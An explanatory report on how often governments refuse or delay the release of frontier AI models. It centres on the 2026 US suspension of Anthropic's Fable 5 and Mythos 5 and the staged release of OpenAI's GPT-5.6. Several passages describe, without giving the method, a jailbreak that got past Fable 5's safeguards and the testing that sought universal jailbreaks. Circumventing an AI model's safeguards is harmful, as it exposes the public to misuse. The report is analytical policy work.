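# Government clearance of frontier AI models before release: how often it is refused or delayed

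## What counts as a refusal or a delay

Government clearance of an AI model is a government's approval for its release, whether the law requires that approval or the developer waits for it in practice. In the United States, the question of how often clearance might be refused was largely theoretical until June 2026. That month the Commerce Department ordered Anthropic, the company behind the Claude models, to bar foreign nationals from its two most capable models. Anthropic could not sort its users by nationality, so it withdrew both models from everyone (Perez, *The Law of Stop*, 2026). Two weeks later OpenAI, the maker of ChatGPT, held its new GPT-5.6 models back from the public at the administration's request, and only about 20 approved customers could use them at first (AsiaOne, *OpenAI and Anthropic limit new AI models to Trump-approved customers*, 2026). Anyone who plans around the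 release of such models now needs to estimate how often governments will step in, and the estimate depends heavily on what counts as a refusal or a delay.

### Frontier models and the roles of government

A frontier model is an AI model at or near the highest general capability available at the time, so which models qualify changes as the technology improves. The World Internet Conference's *Frontier AI Safety and Governance* (2026) uses this definition and sets no fixed threshold for model size or training compute. *Open Problems in Frontier AI Risk Management* (Ziosi, Plueckebaum and colleagues, 2026) instead stresses that frontier systems are general-purpose and can perform a wide range of tasks.

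Regulators tend to want something they can measure in advance. Belfield (2024), in *Domestic frontier AI regulation, an IAEA for AI, an NPT for AI*, describes how governments settled on training computation as a proxy for capability, because they often learn what a model can do only after its developer has trained it. Belfield treats 10<sup>26</sup> arithmetic operations as the standard threshold. Executive Order 14409, which President Trump signed on 2 June 2026, instead has the director of the National Security Agency decide which models are "covered frontier models", using a classified test of their cyber capabilities (White House, *Promoting Advanced Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security*, 2026). Outsiders therefore cannot list all the models that fall under the order, which makes it difficult to calculate a rate of refusal or delay.

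Governments can play four different roles in a release, and only some of them allow for a refusal in the ordinary sense.

In the mildest arrangement, officials test the model and pass on what they find, but they have no veto, and the developer decides how to respond. Before the launch of Fable 5, one of the two models in the June dispute, the US government and the UK's AI Security Institute helped test its safeguards (the filters, monitoring and access rules meant to stop misuse), according to Anthropic's *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access* (2026).

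Under notification or registration, the developer must tell the government about a model, or enter it on an official register, before some step such as training or public launch. Notification alone doesn't block that step, but registration can if officials are free to leave an entry pending.

*Certified Safe* (2024), a proposal to regulate frontier AI on the model of aircraft certification, defines approval regulation as a scheme in which a firm cannot legally market a product until a regulator explicitly approves it, based on experiments that demonstrate its safety. Belfield describes a similar "release gate". A model that failed at this gate would not necessarily be barred permanently, since the regulator could ask for more tests, stronger safeguards or further training.

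The remaining role is a power to restrict a model after release, which few laws clearly grant. Perez surveyed forty AI governance instruments from the United States, Europe, China, Korea and Vietnam and found binding requirements about stopping a system in only seven.

The United States tests models but formally has no veto over their release, since the order disclaims any "mandatory governmental licensing, preclearance, or permitting requirement". In June, however, it used export controls to restrict models already on the market. The United Kingdom also tests models without a veto. The European Union requires notification of the largest models and can restrict them. China requires registration before a public launch.

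The American arrangement is the hardest to classify. The law firm Greenberg Traurig described the June directive as the first known US use of export controls of this kind, and *Sovereign by necessity?* (2026) concludes that an administrative order can remove a commercially hosted frontier model at any time and without notice. The delay of OpenAI's GPT-5.6 had an even weaker legal basis. Perez notes that it rested on voluntary agreements, and Quartz (2026) reported that the government-curated list of customers went beyond the framework in the June order. A count limited to formal permits would miss this delay.

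### Seven outcomes, and one example with three rates

| Outcome | Meaning |
|---|---|
| Clearance | The government gives its go-ahead for release. |
| Conditional clearance | The go-ahead covers only certain users, uses or safeguards. |
| Delay | Because of the review, release comes later than the developer planned, or later than the official deadline. |
| Adverse first decision | The regulator's first answer is anything other than approval. |
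| Withdrawal | The applicant takes the product back before a decision, often because refusal looks likely. |
| Lasting refusal | The product never gets clearance in any form close to the one submitted. |
| Suspension | Government action takes a released product off the market. |

A single model can fall into several of these categories. Mythos 5, the more powerful of Anthropic's two models, was suspended on 12 June and conditionally cleared on 26 June, when the government restored access for a small group of cyber defenders and infrastructure providers. Fable 5 stayed offline until 1 July. GPT-5.6 was conditionally cleared and delayed at the same time. These three releases count as three government interventions but no lasting refusals.

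The definition of a refusal can greatly change the reported rate. Suppose an agency receives 100 applications. It approves 70 at the first attempt and another 20 after the applicants fix something and resubmit. Applicants withdraw 6, and the agency formally refuses 4. The agency can truthfully report a refusal rate of 4%, counting only its formal refusals. An investor who cares only whether a product ever reaches the market would add the withdrawals and get 10%. Counting every application that wasn't approved at the first attempt gives 30%. If all 6 withdrawals came before any decision, the agency made only 94 first decisions, of which 24, or about 26%, were adverse.

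The 30% figure is relevant to a company that has set a launch date and a marketing budget, but the 10% figure is much more accurate for forecasting whether a model will ever reach the public.

Published approval rates for the same agency can differ widely. *What is the Probability of Receiving a U.S. Patent?* (Carley and Hegde) followed 2.15 million applications to the US patent office from 1996 to mid-2013 and found that 55.8% became patents without continuation procedures, which let an applicant create a related application from an earlier one. *Patent Applications and the Performance of the U.S. Patent and Trademark Office* (Cotropia, Quillen and Webster, 2015) put the grant rate for nearly the same years at about 92% after correcting for refiled applications. Much of the gap comes from how second attempts are counted. If an inventor abandons one application and refiles, an analyst can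 record either a failure followed by a new case or a single attempt that is still alive. The same question will arise whenever an AI developer responds to an objection by retraining a model or adding a filter and then submits it again, perhaps under a new version number.

The approval rate also depends on whether cases are grouped by filing date or resolution date. Crouch (2026) grouped US patent applications by filing month and found that, excluding those still pending, 82% of applications from early 2020 had become patents. *The Real-Time View* (Crouch, 2026) grouped cases by the month in which the office resolved them and reported 75%. Grouping by filing date follows one set of applications to its end, but the result describes the agency as it was some years ago. Grouping by resolution date gives a current figure but combines applications filed at different times.

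Refusal rates are easy to miscalculate. A law blogger (Written Description, 2015) told a conference that the true abandonment rate for US patents was about 9%, then learned from a researcher in the audience that it was nearer 30%. The lower figure came from comparing one year's refilings with the same year's abandonments, although the abandoned applications had been filed years earlier. The higher figure came from tracing each application to its outcome.

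### The cases that never arrive

All of these rates are calculated from the applications that an agency received. They therefore leave out products that were never submitted, which include some of the most important cases. This is known as the denominator problem. Suppose that in the invented example another 50 developers each dropped a product after an official informally told them not to bother applying. The agency's formal refusal rate would still be 4%, but 60 of the 150 products that might have reached the market, or 40%, would not have reached it.

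*Regulatory Errors with Endogenous Agendas* (Carpenter and Ting, 2007) models this filtering formally. A firm knows more about its product than the regulator does, and at each stage it can submit the product, run a costly public experiment or give up. If the product has quality *x*, the firm gains *x* from approval, while the regulator gains *x* − *k*, where *k* measures how much more cautious the regulator is than the firm. Neither gains anything from a refusal, and the firm has already paid for its experiments and application. Firms with good private information and good early results therefore tend to submit first, while those with worse results either keep experimenting or withdraw. As a result, the regulator deters the worst products without having to reject them, but has trouble telling apart products on either side of its standard.

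In this model, when submission costs more, each submission is more credible because a firm will not pay to submit a product it expects to fail. The regulator therefore accepts a larger share of submissions. So we cannot tell from a low refusal rate alone whether a regulator is lenient, or strict with standards that everybody knows.

The US Foreign Intelligence Surveillance Court, which rules on government requests for national-security wiretaps, approved more than 99% of final applications. Critics cited this rate for years as proof that the court was a rubber stamp. In a letter to the Senate, the court said that the government had changed many other applications before final submission or withheld them, often after a hint that a judge would say no (Foreign Intelligence Surveillance Court, 2013). Over one three-month period, the court demanded changes to 24.4% of applications (Connecticut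 Public, 2013).

Later statistics include some of this earlier bargaining. The Justice Department relayed the court's figures for 2025: 157 proposed orders granted, 82 modified, 15 denied in part and 3 denied in full. These figures include proposals that the government withdrew after learning that the court would not grant them as submitted. By these figures, the court denied about 1% of proposed orders in full, and about 39% did not go through as proposed.

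The denominator problem is likely to be severe for frontier AI, because a handful of companies talk to officials continually and a developer can respond to a private objection by keeping a model for internal use or weakening it before launch. Fable 5 was the same underlying model as Mythos 5 with added classifiers, filters that diverted requests about cybersecurity, biology and chemistry to a weaker model. Whatever Anthropic's reasons for that design, a count of refusals will miss changes of this sort made before release.

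### Late compared with what?

A delay can only be measured against a baseline. Suppose a developer plans to release a model on 1 March, a review of the usual length would end on 1 April, and the legal deadline is 1 May. If the regulator clears the model on 15 April, the clearance is 45 days late by the developer's plan, 14 days late by the usual review time, and 16 days early by the legal deadline.

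Measuring delay against the developer's plan comes closest to what most people mean by the word, but outsiders rarely see the plan, and a company that expects a slow review may have already allowed for it. Measuring against the usual review time misses delays when an agency is slow with everyone. Legal deadlines are public, but legislatures can change them. *Certified Safe* notes that the US drug law of 1938 gave the Food and Drug Administration 60 days to block an unsafe medicine, and that amendments in 1962 raised this to 180. A 100-day review would have been late under the old limit but not under the new one.

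None of the American AI cases has a firm baseline for measuring delay. When OpenAI began its limited preview on 26 June, OpenAI's *Previewing GPT‑5.6 Sol* (2026) promised general availability "in the coming weeks" but gave no date. The public release followed 13 days later, on 9 July, but without a planned date one cannot say how much of that time the government added. The executive order does not supply a deadline either. Its 30 days of government access come before the developer releases the model to "other trusted partners", the selected organisations that get it ahead of the public, whereas AsiaOne described the framework as allowing a review of up to 30 days before public release. The order does not limit the time between release to those partners and general release, or require the government to reach a decision by any date.

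For a late release to count, the government review must also have caused the delay. In November 2026 Anthropic postponed its next frontier model by six weeks to work on security, and its chief executive, Dario Amodei, said the wait could grow if progress by January was unsatisfactory, according to CyberScoop's *Anthropic announces six-week delay for latest frontier model to address security* (2026). The company made that decision itself, so it does not count as a delay caused by government clearance.

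### Base rates and reference classes

A base rate is how often an outcome occurred in a set of comparable past cases. If a regulator turned back 30 of the last 100 applications at the first attempt, 30% is a sensible first estimate for the next one, which a forecaster can then adjust for the details of that case.

A reference class is the set of past cases chosen as comparable, and choosing it takes judgment. In the patent study that Written Description discussed, more than 80% of applications in electronics eventually led to patents, compared with 69% in computers and communications and 60% in drugs. Carley and Hegde also found that small firms did worse than large ones. A small company with a new medical sensor could therefore reasonably base its expectations on the record for electronics, medical inventions or small firms, and each would lead it to expect something different. Counting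 only small makers of medical sensors would give cases more like its own, but might leave too few for a reliable estimate.

The closest precedents for forecasting decisions on frontier models are the American interventions of 2026, but they are few and began under improvised rules. Agencies that license medicines, reactors or exports have far longer records, but their products, legal powers and incentives differ from those in AI. A rate borrowed from another field must also measure the outcome being forecast. The share of medicines that a regulator declines to approve on first application can inform an estimate of adverse first decisions on AI models, but it would overstate the chance of a lasting refusal if many of those medicines are approved later.

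## The United States in June and July 2026: Fable 5, Mythos 5 and GPT-5.6

The events of June began on 7 April 2026, when Anthropic announced Claude Mythos Preview and chose not to release it widely. The company judged the model too dangerous because it was unusually good at finding and exploiting flaws in software. Nolan (2026) reported that Anthropic feared an increase in large-scale AI-driven cyberattacks within the year. It gave the model only to organisations that could use it for defence, through a programme called Project Glasswing. The launch partners included Apple, Google, Microsoft and JPMorganChase, and Anthropic extended access to more than 40 other organisations that build or maintain critical software. Mythos Preview is a different model from Mythos 5, which Anthropic released in June.

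On 29 April an administration official said that the White House opposed Anthropic's plan to give roughly 70 more companies and organisations access to the model, according to Lowenkron and Anderson in *Anthropic plan to expand Mythos access opposed by White House*. Unnamed sources told the Wall Street Journal that officials doubted whether Anthropic had enough computing power to serve more users without slowing the government's own use. There was also a security worry, because a small group of unauthorised users had got into the model on the day it was announced. Anthropic replied that "compute is not a constraint" and that it was still discussing additional partners with the government, according to Axios' *Washington has a new Anthropic problem* (2026).

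On 2 June, 34 days after that objection, Anthropic announced that Glasswing would grow from about 50 organisations to about 200. The company had worked with the US government on the expansion, according to Reuters' *Anthropic Mythos access to quadruple to about 200 Glasswing partners* (2026). The final expansion was about twice as large as the one officials had opposed. No formal count of refusals would include this episode, because officials only told Anthropic that they disagreed. It is also unclear how much of the 34-day gap was due to their objection, since Anthropic had published no date for the smaller expansion and each new partner had to meet security requirements first.

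Meanwhile the government was widening its access to models before release. On 5 May the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), a testing body within the Commerce Department, announced agreements with Google DeepMind, Microsoft and xAI. The agreements let CAISI evaluate models before and after release, including in classified settings, and developers often supply versions with safeguards reduced or removed. By then CAISI had completed more than 40 evaluations, including some of unreleased leading models, according to NIST's *CAISI Signs Agreements Regarding Frontier AI National Security Testing*.

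Those 40 evaluations are not a sound denominator for a refusal rate. They cover both released and unreleased models, and could include several evaluations of the same one. CAISI also had no formal approval to give or withhold. The figure suggests, however, that officials had tested many models without publicly restricting them.

### Executive Order 14409

President Trump nearly abandoned the order meant to make this testing routine. He called off a signing event on 21 May, saying he disliked parts of the text and did not want to endanger America's lead over China. David Sacks, an investor who advises Trump on technology, had reportedly warned that a voluntary review might one day become mandatory (Gizmodo, *Here's the Executive Order on AI That Gave Trump Cold Feet*). Senior aides then persuaded Trump that the administration could not put off a framework indefinitely (University of Georgia,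 *This Is How Trump Finally Signed the AI Executive Order*). He signed a revised version on 2 June, without a ceremony.

The main change was to cut the government's maximum early access from 90 days in the May draft to 30 in the signed order. The rest of the section on frontier models is almost identical in both, including the clause that disclaims mandatory licensing.

That section gave the Treasury, War and Homeland Security departments 60 days, until 1 August, to develop a classified process for measuring the cyber capabilities of AI models. The director of the National Security Agency (NSA) must consult other officials, including the national cyber director and the president's science adviser, before setting the threshold for covered frontier models.

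By the same date, the departments had to design a voluntary framework under which developers could ask whether a model in development counts as covered, give the government access to a covered model, and work with officials to choose the trusted partners that receive it early.

The government's 30 days of access come before a model's release to trusted partners. Many news reports, including O'Brien (2026), *Trump killed his own AI order, then quietly signed another one*, incorrectly said they come before public release. If a developer plans to give a model to trusted partners on 1 September, the government could have access from 2 August. Under the order, the public release could then follow in mid-September or in December.

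The disclaimer applies only to the order's section on frontier models. Officials cannot cite that section as authority to require a licence, but a later clause preserves the powers that other laws give federal agencies. Ten days after the signing, the Commerce Department used one of those powers against Anthropic.

Anthropic, OpenAI and Google welcomed the order. The White House said that it was "NOT conducting oversight of all new models" and that such oversight would chill free speech and innovation. Juan Londoño, an analyst at the libertarian Cato Institute, approved of the voluntary approach but told O'Brien that the NSA director had too much discretion. He worried that the government could "weaponize" the policy against companies it was fighting, and cited Anthropic, which was then in a legal dispute with the Pentagon over military uses of its models.

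### The suspension of Fable 5 and Mythos 5

Anthropic released Fable 5 to the public on Tuesday 9 June and, the same day, gave Mythos 5, the version with fewer safeguards, to a small number of Glasswing partners. Before the launch, testers including US officials had spent thousands of hours looking for jailbreaks, which are ways of prompting a model to get past its safeguards, in Fable 5. None of them found a universal jailbreak, meaning one that unlocks a wide range of harmful abilities, according to Anthropic's *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access to Fable 5* (2026).

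The government changed its position three days after the launch. Researchers at Amazon, a major investor in Anthropic, had found a way past some of Fable 5's safeguards. PBS reported that Amazon's chief executive, Andy Jassy, raised the matter with White House officials on Friday 12 June and that the president shared the concern.

Axios' *How Amazon and the White House ended Anthropic's Fable* (2026) reported that officials spent hours that day trying to persuade Anthropic to withdraw its latest model. According to a source at Anthropic, the government called at 1 pm and gave the company 90 minutes to take down both models because of a "national security threat", without giving further details. Anthropic received a formal letter at 5:21 pm.

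In the letter, Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick ordered Anthropic not to give foreign nationals access to either model, anywhere in the world, without a licence. He threatened civil and criminal penalties for disobeying, according to Bloomberg's *Lutnick's Letter to Anthropic Warned of Curbs on Top AI Models*. The Harvard Law Review identified the letter as an "is informed" requirement, which the Commerce Department uses to tell a particular company that it needs a licence for a particular product. The law firm HSF Kramer (2026) pointed out that the department had used the same tool to restrict Nvidia's exports to China.

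Formally, this was a new licensing requirement that did not apply to American users, but they also lost access when Anthropic withdrew both models from all users.

S&P Global (2026) reported that Jeffrey Kessler, who heads the Commerce bureau responsible for export controls, later told a House committee that other agencies had not formally reviewed the directive and that the law did not require them to. Members of Congress had already written to Lutnick on 18 June about what they called "a significant new application of export control authorities" (Office of Rep. Liccardo, *Recent Application of Export Administration Regulations*, 2026).

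Lutnick's letter did not specify the security concern, so the government's reasons came out gradually. Sacks wrote that weekend that a trusted partner of both sides had found a jailbreak, and that the administration had asked Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, to fix it or withdraw the model. Sacks said Amodei refused, Fortune (2026) reported. According to Tom's Hardware (2026), Sacks also denied any connection with the company's earlier disputes with the government and called the problem easy to resolve.

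Semafor's *White House's export limits on Anthropic linked to concerns about Chinese access* reported a different explanation, that officials suspected a Chinese organisation had gained access to Mythos. Semafor could not establish which organisation it was, how it gained access, or how the White House found out. If the report is right, the jailbreak was only part of the reason for the controls, and the public argument about how serious it was left out another important part.

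Anthropic complied but called the directive a misunderstanding. It said the government had given it only verbal evidence of a narrow jailbreak, and argued that applying the same standard to every developer would "essentially halt all new model deployments". The company did not object to a government veto in principle, but wanted it to be based on a statute and a transparent process.

### How the models came back

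Mythos 5 returned first. In a letter on 26 June, Lutnick wrote that talks with Anthropic had "yielded significant progress" and that appropriate safeguards were in place, according to Axios' *Commerce Department greenlights limited return of Anthropic's Mythos* (2026). He dropped the licence requirement for organisations listed in an annex to the letter. According to the law firm Mayer Brown (2026), the exemption also covered foreign employees of those organisations and of Anthropic. It did not apply to Fable 5.

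Mythos 5, the more dangerous version, became available again before Fable 5, which had stronger safeguards. This was probably because officials could vet the short list of Mythos 5 users, whereas anyone with an account could use Fable 5. If so, a developer facing an objection could probably get a powerful model to selected customers sooner than it could convince officials that the public version was safe.

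On 30 June Lutnick lifted the remaining controls, writing that a licence was "no longer required" for either model, according to Cybersecurity News' *U.S. Lifts Export Controls on Claude Fable 5 and Mythos 5* (2026). Fable 5 became available worldwide again the next day. *Anthropic's AI models are back online after a two-week government standoff* (Bove, 2026) calls the settlement a fragile truce.

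Anthropic's main technical change was a new classifier trained to recognise the technique in Amazon's report. It blocks that technique in more than 99% of cases, according to Anthropic's *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026), but it also interrupts harmless coding and debugging work more often than before. CAISI tested the old and new safeguards and, according to Anthropic, considered both extraordinarily strong.

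Anthropic also promised to give officials expanded early access to future models that advance capabilities relevant to national security, and to those models' safeguards. It said it would tell the government quickly about significant jailbreaks and set aside staff and computing power for joint research. These promises probably helped to bring the models back, since Lutnick's letter of 26 June mentioned a commitment to work on "protocols and standards and releases". Outsiders cannot tell how much they mattered compared with the classifier.

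Anthropic and the government had no agreed way to judge how serious a jailbreak is. Anthropic has since begun drafting a scale with Amazon, Microsoft, Google and other partners. Their draft would score jailbreaks by how much they add to what an attacker can do with existing tools, how many kinds of attack they help with, how much effort it takes to turn them into a real attack, and how easily someone could obtain them. Anthropic would have scored Amazon's finding low by those criteria. The government has not published its own scale, so it is hard to predict which flaw would trigger another suspension.

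### Whether the danger was overstated

Anthropic tested whether Amazon's technique had unlocked abilities in Fable 5 that other models lacked. Several less capable models, including OpenAI's GPT-5.5 and the Chinese model Kimi K2.7, found the same software vulnerabilities as Fable 5. In one case Fable 5 had also written code showing how an attacker could exploit a vulnerability. Every model Anthropic tried could do the same, including the small Claude Haiku 4.5.

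Outside specialists reached conclusions similar to those of the company, which had an interest in the result. Alex Stamos, a former security chief at Facebook, reviewed an analysis of Amazon's research and said that "pretty much nobody in the cybersecurity industry" saw a factual basis for the action, AsiaOne reported. Several cybersecurity leaders signed a letter urging the government to reverse the action, arguing that the same jailbreak worked on other models, according to eWeek's *Fable 5 Shutdown Sparks Clash Between Anthropic, Washington, and Cybersecurity Experts*.

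These criticisms are strong against the claim that the specific finding was dangerous, but weaker against a more general worry about the safeguards. Fable 5 shares its underlying model with Mythos 5, which Anthropic describes as better at finding and exploiting vulnerabilities than any other model and all but the most skilled human experts. Fable 5's safeguards keep those abilities from the public, so an official might reasonably treat any gap in them as a warning, even if the first thing to get through was harmless. Anthropic responds that it deliberately set the classifiers to block many harmless requests as a safety margin, and that Amazon's technique got past them only for requests within that margin.

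Before June, some industry experts had told Reuters that fears of unrestrained hacking with Mythos Preview were exaggerated. Sacks also complained that Amodei had alarmed Washington in April by describing the model as a cyber weapon, though he allowed that "there was some truth to it". The 12 June directive looks like an overreaction to the jailbreak, at least on the public evidence. This should not reassure forecasters much, because a government that overreacts will intervene more often than the level of danger would suggest.

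### The staged release of GPT-5.6

OpenAI had been discussing its next model, GPT-5.6, with the administration since before the action against Anthropic. In late June the White House offices for cybersecurity and science policy asked the company to release the model only to a small set of approved partners at first. According to Axios' *Trump administration asks OpenAI to limit next model release*, this was the first time the US government had asked an American AI company to restrict a model before its launch.

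This time the government intervened because of GPT-5.6's general level of ability, not a known flaw in its safeguards. A source told Axios that the model had prompted the intervention because it had "Mythos-like" capability, and that this was what now happened "with models of that caliber". Officials feared that foreign militaries or intelligence services could use such models to exploit software weaknesses (Holmberg, 2026, *ChatGPT creator to launch 'strongest model yet' after delay*).

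OpenAI's results partly support the comparison. On ExploitBench, a test of the ability to exploit vulnerabilities, the flagship version, Sol, was competitive with Mythos Preview while generating about a third as much text. But in tests on the Chromium and Firefox browsers, Sol found bugs and some components of an attack but did not produce a complete attack on its own. OpenAI therefore placed it below the "Critical" level for cyber risk in its safety framework. The company had also used more than 700,000 hours of GPU time on automated searches for universal jailbreaks. The request still applied to Sol and to the two cheaper versions, Terra and Luna, and OpenAI held back all three.

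The preview began on 26 June. Roytburg and Nolan (2026) report in *OpenAI agrees to stagger rollout of its most powerful model* that OpenAI sent the government the names of proposed customers and officials gave feedback. OpenAI presented its participation as voluntary, but said this kind of process should not become the "long-term default" because it kept the best tools from users, businesses and cyber defenders. It agreed to the request because it thought this was the surest way to a general release within weeks.

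CAISI then ran further tests, and OpenAI sent technical experts to Washington to answer questions. *OpenAI releases GPT-5.6 after US government approval* (Stan, 2026) reported that Lutnick, Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent and National Cyber Director Sean Cairncross took part in the review. On 7 July OpenAI announced that it would release the models to the public on 9 July. In the meantime it opened the preview to users worldwide, according to Engadget's *OpenAI gets permission to roll out GPT-5.6 to the public*.

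According to Smillie (2026), in *Altman says OpenAI made 'many changes' during talks with U.S.*, OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, said the company had made "many changes" during the talks but did not describe any of them, so it is hard to say what changed between the preview and the public release. Axios' *OpenAI releases GPT-5.6 and ChatGPT Work tool* (2026) reported that Altman called the government's technical abilities "impressive" and expected the next review to go more smoothly. He supported government testing as long as the process was "understandable, fair and quick".

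The administration's decision on GPT-5.6 counts as a clearance, although the White House denied giving one. After Axios' *Scoop* (2026) reported a "green light" from the administration, a White House official responded that "no such permission is required or granted" and that companies alone decide when and how widely to release their models. The official described the executive order correctly, but OpenAI still waited for the government before going ahead. According to Axios' earlier source, Lutnick had also wanted to be sure that every relevant part of the government had "tested and approved" the model.

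Critics objected more to the lack of rules than to the testing itself. Dean Ball, a former AI adviser to the Trump administration, said the United States had had an "informal" licensing regime with no consistent rules since Mythos. Representative Lori Trahan, a Democrat who co-wrote a bill to regulate AI, complained that appointees were deciding "company by company" who could use the newest models. Without published criteria or a right of appeal, a company the government turned down would have no clear way to contest the decision.

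### Counting the interventions

| Release | Restriction | First easing or end | Days | Outcome |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Fable 5 | Export controls, 12 June | Controls lifted, 30 June | 18 | Suspension, then clearance |
| Mythos 5 | Export controls, 12 June | Access for listed organisations, 26 June | 14 | Suspension, then conditional clearance |
| GPT-5.6 | Approved customers only, 26 June | Public release, 9 July | 13 | Conditional clearance and delay, then clearance |

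The three periods are similar in length but measure different things. For Anthropic's models, the periods measure how long a restriction interrupted a product already in use. Fable 5's users waited 19 days, because access resumed the day after the controls ended. The 14 days for Mythos 5 count only the time until its partial return. After the controls ended on 30 June, Anthropic was still coordinating with the government on access for its wider group of Glasswing partners.

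GPT-5.6's general release came 13 days after its limited release, but the government may not have caused all of that delay. OpenAI had planned two more weeks of human testing before the general launch, and it gave uncertainty about the model's capabilities as its own reason for a phased release. On the other hand, earlier talks with officials could have delayed the start of the preview, and the 13 days would not include that delay. Altman had told employees that he hoped for a general release a "couple of weeks later", so the model came out roughly when the company expected once it had agreed to the request.

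Only GPT-5.6 received something like an adverse first decision. OpenAI wanted a broad release, and the government first asked for a narrower one. Fable 5 is harder to classify, because the government helped to test it, let the launch proceed and then intervened within three days. A count of only pre-release decisions would omit that intervention, the most disruptive of the summer. The total also depends on what counts as one case. A single letter covered both of Anthropic's models, and GPT-5.6 was a family of three, so the same events could be counted as two interventions, three releases or five models.

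The choice of which releases to compare them with matters more. Meta and SpaceXAI also released updated models in the week of GPT-5.6's launch, and Axios described both companies as trying to catch up with the leaders. If the comparison includes every such release, the government was far from intervening in all of them. If it includes only models with cyber abilities near those of Mythos, the government resisted or restricted all four known cases, counting its objection to the wider use of Mythos Preview.

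The narrower class fits the government's stated reasons better, but four cases from two companies are too few for a reliable forecast. People may also have started calling some models "Mythos-like" because officials were worried about them. The class is likely to grow quickly. In early June Anthropic estimated that other providers would make AI as powerful as Mythos Preview widely available within six to 12 months.

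## Frontier model releases under the US framework since August 2026

On 3 August a White House official confirmed that the administration had finished the voluntary framework called for by the June order. The official gave no details but said the White House would discuss it with industry the next day, according to CBS News' *Trump administration finalizes AI framework, official says*. The leading American developers have since released at least five flagship models under rules the public has not seen.

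### What outsiders know about the framework

Stanciuc (2026), in *US finalises voluntary tests for AI models’ hacking powers*, reports that the framework sets out tests of how well a frontier model can attack computer systems. Allen (2026), in *Uncovering the Trump administration's secret rules for AI model release*, adds that the framework covers models whose developers do not release their code. If so, models that anyone can download would not be reviewed, and a count of the framework's decisions should exclude them.

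Few people outside the government have read the framework. In August the White House previewed it to selected technology companies and generally left out smaller and open-source developers, according to *A secret AI review framework is an incumbent advantage* (Stan, 2026). In September more than 25 organisations from the left and right asked the White House to publish it, arguing that secrecy entrenches the biggest developers. A large company that has seen the framework can plan its launch around a review, but a newcomer does not know what officials will ask for or how long they will take.

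Protect Democracy, a nonprofit, requested the documents under the Freedom of Information Act on 7 August and sued on 1 September. The government soon handed over 132 pages, but they revealed very little, according to Marcus (2026) in *Secret US AI evaluation framework has been partly revealed*. The two sides reached an agreement that month, and a court filing on 15 September narrowed the request to the framework itself, the identities of the trusted partners, the legal authority for the scheme, and the terms on which companies join a related clearinghouse called GOLD EAGLE.

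On 30 October the government refused to release any of the records it had found, despite the September agreement, according to The Information's *Trump Administration Refuses to Release Information on AI Testing Framework*. It withheld 30 records totalling 60 pages on grounds that included national security, commercial confidentiality and legal privilege, according to Bot Mutiny's *White House Withholds All 30 AI Framework Records* (2026). A court could still reject those grounds.

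The government had to supply an index of what it was withholding, which lists the framework as a seven-page document dated 31 July. That length leaves little room for detailed criteria, so much probably depends on the classified tests and on officials' judgment. The only record the government cited on legal authority is a draft executive order from 24 May, nine days before Trump signed the final version. This suggests that the June order is the framework's only legal basis.

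The other 28 records, which are more useful for counting, are emails and one Commerce Department letter telling AI companies which trusted partners may use a covered model before its release. The government chose these partners from confidential customer lists it had received. OpenAI's preview of GPT-5.6 worked in much the same way, but the records run from 25 June to 17 September, more than two months after that model's public release, so officials were still clearing early users in September. The index does not identify the models, and several emails could concern the same one. The September end date may only reflect when the agencies searched their files.

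In the Federation of American Scientists' *Towards Evidence-Based Frontier AI Safety* (2026), Mingyan Liu objects that no outside expert can check the NSA director's decisions about which models are covered. Liu proposes that federally funded research centres, such as those run by MITRE, assess the evaluation standards, and that the standards agency NIST publish criteria for trusted partners. Liu accepts that an extra assessor would add time. Published criteria would let developers estimate their chances before applying.

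### The White House Accord

On 29 September, Trump and six companies (Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and SpaceX) signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence, a set of voluntary safety commitments. The companies agreed to internal controls, audits and board oversight, according to Mascellino's *Trump, Six AI Giants Sign 'Super Intelligence' Safety Accord* (2026). The Straits Times' *Trump, AI CEOs sign voluntary safety pact, back data centre expansion* (2026) also lists protections against AI systems gaining unintended access.

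The Accord's first deadlines were set on 3 December. The companies have until 31 December to form internal safety teams and hire outside auditors, and minimum standards for their internal controls are due by 31 January 2027, according to Reuters' *Trump's AI task force sets deadline for external auditor* (2026).

Neither the framework nor the Accord gives anyone a veto over a release. Kanchwala points out in *Which Tech Leaders Signed The Voluntary Super Intelligence Accord* that the Accord creates no legally binding rules, and Basu (2026) describes it in *Trump's AI "constitution" crowns day of accelerating ambition* as an instruction to companies to police themselves. Even if an auditor finds a serious problem, the company still decides whether to launch. To stop a model, the government has to use another power, such as June's export controls, and it can do so whether or not the developer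 has joined either scheme.

The Accord could become stricter. Trump plans a 10-person board to oversee AI safety, The Straits Times reported. The White House is also considering making the commitments binding regulation, according to Open Magazine's *Super Intelligence, Safety Promises*. If it does, a failed audit might become a reason to refuse a model. The January standards will give the first indication of what such an audit would examine.

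### Eight releases since June

The table below has one row for each main public model. It leaves out cheaper models in the same family, such as GPT-6 Sol, and models that only selected organisations can use, such as Mythos 5.1. "Not established" means that the evidence used for the table does not settle the point, so there may still have been a review or delay.

| Model | Announced | Public release | US government review | Delay and cause |
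|---|---|---|---|---|
| Fable 5 (Anthropic) | 9 June | 9 June | Officials helped to test it before launch | No known delay before launch; export controls took it offline from 12 June to 1 July |
| GPT-5.6 (OpenAI) | 26 June | 9 July | Government tests and review by senior officials | 13 days after the limited preview; at least partly at the government's request |
| Fable 5.1 (Anthropic) | 1 September | 1 September | Not established | Not established |
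| GPT-6 Astra (OpenAI) | 1 September | In stages from 3 September | Not established | Delay of unstated length; OpenAI's own safety work |
| Muse Wonder (Meta) | 12 October | Not established | Not established | Not established |
| Fable 5.2 (Anthropic) | November, by the 17th | November, by the 17th | Not established | Not established |
| GPT-6.2 Astra (OpenAI) | 17 November | 17 November | Not established | Not established |
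| Gemini 4 (Google) | Not established | By early December | Not established | Not established |

The blog post *GPT-6 Astra goes critical and OpenAI keeps the key* (2026) gives the date for Fable 5.1, and Meta's announcement gives the date for Muse Wonder. Anthropic introduced Fable 5.2 in November, and on the 17th OpenAI was already comparing GPT-6.2 Astra's results with Fable 5.2's, according to Newsroom America's *OpenAI Launches GPT-6.2 Astra and Sol, Claiming Frontier Performance at Lower Cost* (2026). OpenAI released GPT-6.2 Astra to paying ChatGPT users and outside developers the day it announced the model, according to Rojas's *OpenAI launches GPT-6.2 Astra and Sol AI models* (2026).

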